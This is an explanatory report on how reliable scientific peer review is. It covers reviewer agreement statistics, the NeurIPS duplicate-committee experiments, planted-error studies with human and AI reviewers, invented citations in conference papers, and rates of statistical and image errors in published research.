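Suppose two reviewers score the same six papers from 1 to 10, and each recommends accepting any paper they give at least 7. These scores are invented:

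| Paper | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | Both accept |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | Split |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 | Both reject |
| D | 3 | 7 | 5 | Split |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 | Both reject |
| F | 1 | 3 | 2 | Both reject |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. The calculation starts with the variance of each paper's two scores, which is half the squared difference between them. This variance is 2 for paper A and 8 for paper B. The average across the six papers, 4, is the variance that comes from reviewers.

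The six average scores also have a variance of 4. Some of this comes from reviewers too, because each average reflects only two people's opinions. Averaging two scores halves the reviewers' variance, so reviewers account for 2 and the papers for the other 2:

intraclass correlation = 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.33

The intraclass correlation is 1 when reviewers always give a paper the same score, and 0 when one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

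Cohen's kappa uses recommendations instead of scores. The two reviewers agree on four of the six papers, or 67%, but they would often agree by luck. Each accepts a third of the papers. If they decided at random at that rate, both would accept 1/9 of the papers and both would reject 4/9, so they would agree on 5/9, or 56%. Kappa measures how far the reviewers get from chance towards perfect agreement:

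kappa = (0.67 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.25

Both statistics depend on the papers as well as the reviewers. If you keep only the four papers with the highest averages (A to D), the estimated intraclass correlation drops to zero, even though the scores haven't changed. Those four averages are so close that the reviewers' differences hide any differences between the papers. Statisticians call this range restriction.

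Kappa can also be low when reviewers agree most of the time. Two reviewers who each reject 90% of papers would agree on 82% by chance, so if they agree on 84%, their kappa is only 0.11. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses data from a German journal to compare Cohen's kappa with an alternative version, and argues that researchers should reconsider the common view that peer review is unreliable. The journal's reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject.

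### What studies of journals and funders found

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17 and the average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the papers.

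Even 0.34 may be too high. Studies that covered more manuscripts tended to find less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues think this is because small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement. When they used a method that gives large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. They found no clear difference between journals that hide authors' names from reviewers and journals that don't. They also found no clear difference between disciplines, but only seven of the measurements in that comparison came from the natural sciences, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

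Research funders have also studied agreement among their reviewers, who judge plans instead of finished papers but score them in much the same way. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), copying the agency's own process. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the quality of the applications.

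The NIH had funded all 25 projects, some immediately and others after revision, so this result may not hold for the full range of applications. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show how much a restricted range can lower measured agreement. They took 72 biomedical applications, each with three reviewers, and estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.37 for the full set. When they kept only the applications with the best scores, the estimates were low and sometimes exactly zero. The NIH study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can't reliably rank strong proposals against each other, but it doesn't show that they can't tell strong proposals from weak ones. Unreliable ranking of strong proposals is still a problem for a funder that can pay for fewer than one application in ten.

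For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) collected about 26 reviews for each of 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of only 0.2. The same caution applies here, because the NIH had eventually funded all of these projects as well.

*Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, avoids the problem of looking only at successful applicants. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder.

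The funder with the lowest value, the Foundation Dam, also had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores. Its reviewers were typically only about half a point from their group's average on a seven-point scale, but the applications' scores were so close together that half a point was enough to change their order. Applications with similar scores may also help explain why Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among experts scoring proposals for European Union research grants. They measured agreement by how far apart the experts' scores were, and suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason for it.

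### What extra reviewers buy

Averaging more reviews reduces the reviewers' share of the variation. With k reviewers, their variance falls to 1/k of what it was, while the variance between papers stays the same. If r is the intraclass correlation for one review, the reliability of the average of k reviews is:

r_k = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.34 and three reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 1.02 ÷ 1.68 = 0.61. If three new people reviewed every paper, their average scores would have a correlation of about 0.61 with the first three reviewers' averages.

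| Reviewers per paper | Reliability if r = 0.34 | Reliability if r = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Each extra reviewer takes as much work as the last but raises reliability less. Going from two reviewers to three raises it by 0.10, while going from 17 to 18 raises it by 0.005. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes about 18 reviewers per paper, six times the usual three. For NeurIPS 2026, that would mean about 553,000 reviews, or 27 for each person who reviewed in 2025. Even at two hours per review, they would take about 1.1 million hours instead of 184,000.

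A lower reliability target would still require many reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues use 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability and calculate that the four funders they studied would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it. The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7. Forscher and colleagues estimate that the NIH would need 12 reviewers per application to reach even 0.5.

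These calculations are optimistic because they assume the extra reviewers are as good as the first ones. An editor who has already asked the three people who know a topic best will probably get noisier reviews from the next fifteen. The formula also treats any bias that reviewers share as a real difference between papers. If everyone in a field overrates a fashionable method, averaging more of their scores won't correct the error.

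Getting more reviews for every paper to improve reliability is a poor use of reviewers' time in a field that already has too few of them. Extra reviews make more sense for papers close to the acceptance cutoff, since another opinion on an obviously weak paper is unlikely to change the decision.

### Two committees for the same paper

A conference decision depends on discussion, the authors' response and an area chair's judgement as well as reviewers' scores, so agreement between scores isn't enough to show how repeatable the decisions are. NeurIPS tested the repeatability of its decisions directly in 2014 and 2021.

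The 2014 programme chairs took about 10% of that year's 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. They describe the experiment in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the right expertise. Authors answered both sets of reviews, and the conference took a paper if either committee would have accepted it. The results for the 166 papers that finished the process were:

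| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, which was close to the organisers' predictions (25% from Cortes and 20% from Lawrence). But many researchers were surprised that each committee had rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

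Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a larger version in 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions. They again duplicated 10% of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who didn't know that another copy existed. Of the 882 papers in the analysis, the two committees both accepted 99 and disagreed on 203 (23.0%). The other 580 were papers that both rejected or the authors withdrew.

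To see whether 23% is a lot, compare it with two committees that decide at random. Suppose each accepts a share p of the papers. The chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p). The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average:

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

The real committees therefore disagreed about a third less often than random ones would have, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34.

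Disagreement on 23% of submissions could change about half of the accepted papers because each committee accepted only about 23% of submissions. Out of 100 submissions, the committees would disagree on about 23, and each would accept about half of those. So one committee would reject about 11.5 of the 23 papers that the other accepted. The exact share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected was 50.6%, compared with 77.3% for random decisions. Most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected, and a paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

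Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Most of them probably had bad reviews from both sides, but no committee made a final decision on them. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 203 out of 764, or 26.6%. The share of accepted papers that would change is 50.6% either way, so it is the safer figure to quote.

Some authors also wrote detailed responses only for the copy with the better scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found only 50 papers where the authors commented on just the higher-scoring copy, and NeurIPS accepted only two of those.

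Many disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might reasonably move up or down. Disagreement drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if a split decision counts as agreement whenever the acceptance could have moved down or the rejection could have moved up. The 35.1% for random decisions is no longer the right comparison, because random committees would also disagree less under this looser definition. The lower figure makes the committees look more sensible, but whether a borderline paper is accepted still depends on which committee reviews it. Not every disagreement was over a borderline paper, since for 24 papers one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other was unanimous for rejection.

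The two experiments also give a rough check on the journal figures. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. With three reviewers per committee, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated intraclass correlation for a single review of 0.29 in 2014 and 0.32 in 2021. Both are close to the 0.34 reported by Bornmann and colleagues.

Cortes and Lawrence arrived at a higher figure. They fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014 and concluded that, after correcting for each reviewer's harshness, half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. That is an intraclass correlation of 0.50 for a single review. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but that correlation is between average scores. If single reviews had a value of 0.50, averages of three should have a correlation of 0.75. The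 difference may be because reviewers on the same committee influence each other during discussion, and so agree more with each other than with outsiders. If so, studies that only compare reviewers within one panel overstate how repeatable their judgements are.

The experiments provide no evidence that reviewing became less consistent as NeurIPS grew, but they can't rule it out, because the 2014 sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the same papers.

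Repeating the experiment takes a lot of work, as it added about 10% to the reviewing workload in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to get similar information from ordinary reviews, using ICLR data from 2017 to 2025. It simulates two committees with three reviewers each, and they disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021. Matching one number is encouraging but is a weak test, and a simulation can't replace giving the same papers to different people.

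### Why the best papers are the hardest to agree on

NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlight" presentations. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists. Random lists of that length would have shared about one, so the committees agreed slightly more than chance would predict, though with such small numbers it's hard to say how much more. Each list contained 13 papers that the other set had rejected from the conference.

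Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes about which decisions could move up or down to estimate what would happen if NeurIPS accepted fewer or more papers:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Same figure for random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Without acceptances that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
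| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Random lists also overlap less when they are shorter, which explains some of this. But the committees' advantage over random decisions shrinks too. They did 35% better than chance with the actual decisions, 25% better at a 16% acceptance rate, and only 8% better for the highlights. A higher acceptance rate than NeurIPS used didn't increase the advantage.

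A likely reason is that the papers above a stricter cutoff are closer to it in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, papers in the top 25% are above the cutoff by 0.60 standard deviations on average, while papers in the top 3% are above it by only 0.39, so the same amount of reviewer noise makes the selection less consistent. Choosing highlights is also more subjective, since the chairs consider factors such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience, and more reviews would not fix that. In simulations that Arbuzov and colleagues calibrated on these experiments, going from three reviews to eight helped near the acceptance cutoff but did little for the choice of highlights.

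Grant review shows a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examines whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding cutoff. They did for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The gaps between their scores were larger for the poorer applications, but two reviewers can disagree widely about how bad a proposal is and still agree not to fund it.

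When a venue responds to a surge in submissions by accepting a smaller share, its decisions depend more on chance, and rejected authors have more reason to resubmit elsewhere.

### Noise or real differences of opinion

Reviewers may disagree because they are rushed, misread things, or use the rating scale differently from their colleagues. They may also disagree because they have different expertise and different ideas about what makes research good. In the second case, some disagreement is healthy. An editor who picks a statistician and a surgeon for the same paper wants them to notice different things. Some researchers quoted by Bornmann and colleagues consider too much agreement a sign that the editor chose reviewers who are too alike.

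If reviewers disagree because their scores are noisy, a reviewer who scored the same paper again a few months later would often give a different score, and more time or clearer criteria would bring reviewers closer together. If they disagree because their tastes differ, reviewers would mostly repeat their own scores, and even very well-informed ones would keep disagreeing. They should also agree more about whether a paper is sound than about whether it is important.

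Some of the best evidence that disagreement reflects taste comes from authors. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people with several submissions to NeurIPS 2021 to rank them by scientific contribution. When co-authors ranked the same papers, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, whereas random rankings would have produced disagreement half the time. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about as often as with their co-authors' rankings.

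Co-authors usually know their papers far better than any reviewer could after a few hours, so lack of time can't explain much of their disagreement about how those papers rank. Differences in taste may explain some of it, but people may also favour the paper they worked on most, and papers by the same group may be close in quality, which would make any ranking unstable. Also, only about 36% of the requested rankings were returned.

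In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than average, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. This may be because experts see more to argue about, but funders may also send them the most complicated applications. Reviews that demanded more time and effort had about 6% less disagreement, as you would expect if some disagreement were noise.

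They also found that reviewers' stable habits, such as being consistently harsh or generous, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so adjusting scores for harshness would barely help. More than half of the variation was specific to a particular reviewer and a particular application. That could be either noise or taste, and telling them apart would require the same people to review the same applications twice.

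Reviewers don't seem to agree more about a paper's soundness than about its other qualities. *Structured peer review* reports on a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals in which reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed most often about the paper's flow and structure, at 72% of the time, but only 53% of the time on whether the results supported the conclusions and 52% on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so small differences between them don't mean much. Still, they suggest that reviewers disagree about facts as well as taste.

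One clear source of noise is that reviewers turn opinions into numbers differently, so two people with the same view of a proposal can appear to disagree. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer in the study by Pier and colleagues was consistent from one application to the next, but different reviewers gave different scores for a similar number of weaknesses.

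After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

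Averaging scores is a poor way to handle those last cases, which are neither random noise nor taste. If one reviewer finds a real gap in a proof that two others didn't check, the average will hide the most useful thing anyone said. NeurIPS dealt with this in the experiment by accepting a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers because of such flaws. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS accepted both papers after setting conditions.

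Both readings are probably partly right. An author whose paper was rejected may not care whether the reviewers disagreed because of noise or because they wanted different things from the paper, since a different set of reviewers might have accepted it either way. The difference matters a lot to an editor, because clearer scales and more reviews can reduce noise, but if two experts want different things from a paper, someone has to decide what the journal is for.

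### Agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still make bad decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would always make the same decisions, but the decisions would be worthless. Something a little like this may already happen in grant review. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the quality of the investigator than about any other criterion they studied. The researchers suspect this is because reviewers can count an investigator's grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may not be a good way to choose projects.

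Consistent mistakes can be worse than inconsistent ones. If all reviewers share a prejudice against some type of work, it will be rejected everywhere, but if only some do, it has a decent chance at the next venue, though it will have to be reviewed again there.

To test whether reviewers were right, Cortes and Lawrence compared their scores with the papers' citations about seven years later. For the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, they found no significant correlation (0.05). For 680 rejected papers that they found online, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best ones. Range restriction probably explains some of the difference between the two correlations, since nearly all accepted papers have high scores. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

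People can cite a wrong paper for years, though, so testing whether reviewers catch mistakes requires papers with known errors.

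## How many planted errors reviewers catch

To test whether reviewers notice mistakes, researchers add known errors to a manuscript, send it to a journal's real reviewers and count how many errors each one reports. Unlike studies of agreement, this measures accuracy. Researchers can also calculate the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which they can't do with an ordinary paper because the total number of errors is unknown.

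Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes authors make. Counting only the planted errors caught also ignores mistaken objections, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared 134 reviews by paid experts with an AI model's reviews of the same papers and found that the experts made incorrect claims at about three times the AI's rate.

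### Experiments at medical journals

The best-known experiments with human reviewers took place at medical journals. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, with its authors' permission. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers from the journal's database, of whom 221 replied. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody commented on more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

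The experiment also tested whether hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports would help them find more weaknesses. Neither had a clear effect, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. One group received the paper as an ordinary submission and didn't know about the study. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, which is some evidence that the low scores aren't just a result of taking part in an experiment.

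The largest of these experiments tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited 609 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They used three published reports of randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-taught package, and a third got no training. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, with little difference between the groups. The averages for the later papers were:

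| Major errors found, out of nine | Self-taught | Training day | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, 2–3 months after training | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but even the best group missed almost two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for reviewers' earlier scores, partly because the untrained group had improved. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

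These averages could be too high or too low for ordinary reviewing. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 compared with 2.67), so the later results come from somewhat better reviewers. Some reviewers also found the published originals. A few of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

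### Reviewers who stop at one fatal flaw

A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. If many reviewers stopped early, the counts would understate how many errors they could have found. Schroter and colleagues accept that some may have done this, and King and Worthington describe journal reviewers who search for a fatal flaw on page 3 so they can stop reading.

Stopping early probably doesn't explain most of the missed errors. If it did, reviewers who thought the papers were publishable should have reported more errors than those who recommended rejection, because they had a good reason to list the problems the authors needed to fix. They reported fewer, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where the way people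 were assigned to groups could have favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject them.

This comparison has a problem too. Missing errors is one reason reviewers don't reject a paper, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how many errors the rejecting reviewers noticed but didn't report. But at least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper, which had nine major errors, and stopping at a fatal flaw can't explain the errors they missed.

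If a reviewer stops early and mentions only one flaw, researchers can fix that flaw and submit the rejected paper elsewhere, where the next reviewers have to find the other eight.

### What three reviewers find between them

Journals usually ask more than one person, so the chance that at least one reviewer finds an error matters more than any individual's score. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers found two of eight weaknesses, or 25%. Suppose three reviewers each have a 0.25 chance of finding a given error, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss it is 0.75³, so:

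chance that at least one finds it = 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58

Three reviewers would then find between four and five of the eight weaknesses on average. Finding 90% of them would take eight reviewers.

The real figure is probably lower because reviewers share blind spots. To see why this matters, suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding half of the errors, and nobody ever notices the other half. One reviewer still finds 25% of the errors on average, but adding reviewers helps much less:

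| Reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 38% |
| 3 | 58% | 44% |
| 5 | 76% | 48% |
| 8 | 90% | 50% |

If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of noticing an obvious error, at least one of three will catch it 94% of the time. Adding a third reviewer is a good way to catch a mistake that most experts would spot, but it does little to catch one that experts in the field have never learned to look for.

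Differences in how careful reviewers are don't cause the same problem. If the editor picks reviewers at random, a careful one makes up for a careless one. By choosing reviewers who tend to miss different kinds of errors, the editor can catch more errors than the independent calculation predicts. Suppose half of a paper's errors are statistical and half are clinical. A statistician finds half of the statistical errors and none of the clinical ones, and a surgeon does the reverse. Together they find 50% of all the errors, while two such statisticians would find 38%.

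The experiments with human reviewers don't report enough detail to measure how often reviewers miss the same errors, but a recent experiment with AI reviewers shows how large the overlap can be. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. If the 11 systems in the results table had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have got past all of them. In fact, seven of the 100 were missed by every system. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, so some overlap isn't surprising, but human reviewers who trained in the same field also have a lot in common.

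All seven were omissions, which are harder to notice than problems in the text itself. For example, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that it was missing. Human reviewers may have a similar weakness, since Schroter and colleagues found that the errors reviewers were particularly likely to miss included those about the context of a study.

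A checklist can help reviewers catch omissions. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online checklist of what a clinical trial report should include. They flagged 84% of the items that real trial reports had described inadequately, while the journals' usual peer review flagged only 19%. They also raised more false alarms, flagging 37% of the adequately described items, compared with 20% in the usual process. The usual process flagged good and bad items about equally often, which suggests that its reviewers weren't checking these items systematically.

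Telling AI reviewers what to check seems to help as well. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in ICLR submissions. Two older open models found 12% of them with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to cross-check each submission's claims.

Newer systems do much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest found 57–73% of the subtle errors, though nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones on average. These results aren't directly comparable with the roughly 25% in the medical experiments, because the papers and errors were different.

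### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

To test journals' decisions as well as their reviewers, the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish. The paper had basic flaws that a competent reviewer should have spotted easily. By the time he wrote up the results for *Science* in 2013, 157 journals had accepted it and 98 had rejected it.

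About 60% of those decisions showed no sign of peer review, so the acceptance rate reflects journals skipping review more than reviewers missing errors. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers despite the comments.

Critics objected that Bohannon had no control group of subscription journals. Without one, his test can't show that open-access journals are worse, because subscription journals might have accepted the paper just as often. This objection is plausible because reviewers at established journals also missed most of the planted errors in the medical experiments. The test does show that many journals calling themselves peer-reviewed would publish a plainly flawed paper.

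### Invented references

Language models sometimes invent references, and some authors submit them without checking. These errors are as clear-cut as planted ones, so they work almost like a new planted-error experiment, although nobody inserted them to test reviewers.

The best evidence comes from ACL, a leading conference on language processing, which checked the papers it had accepted for 2026 and found over 100 that cited non-existent literature (*ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*). Software flagged suspicious references, senior organisers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist, and the conference withdrew its acceptance of the papers. The problem had already appeared at similar conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found over 100 affected papers in the main programme and the companion "Findings" volume of EMNLP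 2025.

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented citations (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). The citations were in 51 papers, or about 1%, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three people had reviewed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. But anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so that interest matters less than it would for a claim that AI had written a paper.

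Unlike planted errors, these cases don't give a detection rate, because they only include references that reviewers missed or editors let through. ACL's statement says reviewers had caught many others earlier, leading to desk rejections, but doesn't say how many. If 100 papers got through, for example, stopping 300 others would mean a detection rate of 75%, while stopping 30 would mean 23%.

An invented reference is also weak evidence of whether reviewers checked the science. In a statement quoted by Fortune, NeurIPS suggested that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks what one such reference implies about the rest of a paper, and whether conferences should retract affected papers or let authors correct them. Reviewers can rate a paper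 highly without checking its references. GPTZero also found invented citations in ICLR submissions, including some submissions with average ratings of 8 out of 10.

Reviewers probably miss these errors because they don't look for them. Checking one reference might take a minute, but checking 50 would take 50 minutes, a large part of a four-hour review. Catching invented references doesn't have to use up reviewers' time, because software can do most of the checking and leave people to confirm the suspicious cases, as ACL did.

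## How many published papers contain errors

Reviewers at medical journals missed most of the errors that researchers planted, so they presumably let many real ones into print too. But published research has no single error rate, because an error can be anything from a typing slip to invented data. The estimates are easier to compare on a scale of severity:

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
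| 1. Slip | A detail is wrong, but nothing depends on it | The text refers to the wrong table |
| 2. Inconsistency | Two things in the paper can't both be right | A probability doesn't match the test it came from |
| 3. Conclusion-changing flaw | A main claim fails once someone corrects the error | The proof of the main theorem has an invalid step |
| 4. Fabrication | The authors made up or altered data | A trial's spreadsheet contains copied patients |

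Anyone with a copy of a paper can check it for slips and inconsistencies, but detecting fabrication often requires the raw data. The easiest errors to count are therefore mostly the least serious. Readers also often can't tell whether an impossible number is a typing error or a sign of fabrication.

### Numbers that can't both be right

Psychologists usually report a statistical test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so software can check it without the data. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*,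 did this with statcheck, a program that extracts the three numbers from an article's text, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the reported one.

Statcheck allows for rounding. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < 0.05. The recalculated p-value is 0.055, but the authors could have rounded any value from 1.95 to 2.05, which would give p-values from 0.0613 to 0.0498. Statcheck accepts the result because part of that range is below 0.05. If rounding can't explain a mismatch, statcheck marks an inconsistency. It marks a gross inconsistency if the mismatch also changes whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

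Researchers ran statcheck on 30,717 psychology articles, and it could read tests in 16,695 of them. Of those, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. The rates for individual p-values were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%. The median article had 11 tests, so it had many chances to contain a mistake.

The 12.9% is probably more trustworthy than the 49.6%. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. The program marked 7.2% of p-values as inconsistent, and the human checkers marked 4.3%. Much of the gap was because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, which is technically right but trivial. Rates of gross inconsistencies were almost the same (1.0% and 0.9%). But statcheck detected only about two-thirds of the results that people had found, mainly because it skips tables and unusual formats. It also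 works only on articles that follow psychology's standard reporting style, so these rates may not hold in other fields.

Even a gross inconsistency may be only level 2. If an author types a test statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck flags a gross inconsistency even though the p-value and the conclusion are correct.

A similar check called GRIM works on averages. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible for 20 answers. The explanation may be harmless. If one person skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would average 3.47, and the only mistake would be not reporting the missing answer.

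GRIM's inventors first tried it on 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals, but could test only 71 of them. One reason is that GRIM needs small samples, because with 100 or more people every average with two decimal places is possible. Of the 71 articles, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. The inventors asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, but only three articles needed extensive corrections. The true share needing extensive corrections could be higher if authors with worse problems were less willing to send their data.

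### Duplicated images

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) found that 782 of 20,621 papers (3.8%) inappropriately used the same photograph to represent different experiments. The papers came from 40 biology journals and all mentioned a "Western blot", a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands. Bik checked the images by eye, and a paper counted only if both co-authors agreed with her.

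In 230 of these papers, the same image appeared twice, most likely because someone made a mistake while assembling the figure. In 356, one copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in 196 there were signs of alteration, such as bands copied within an image. The last two groups make up 2.7% of all the papers examined. They are more likely to involve misconduct because such changes take some effort to make, but no one can prove intent from an image alone.

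The 3.8% probably understates how many of these papers had bad data. Bik and colleagues left out retracted papers, didn't check graphs or tables of numbers, and couldn't see whether authors had reused an image from a different paper. The rate also varied between journals, from 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology* to 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects images before publication. Their paper also contains a level 1 error, giving the share of papers from PLOS ONE as 39.8% in one place and 39.5% in another. The second figure is right, and the error doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.

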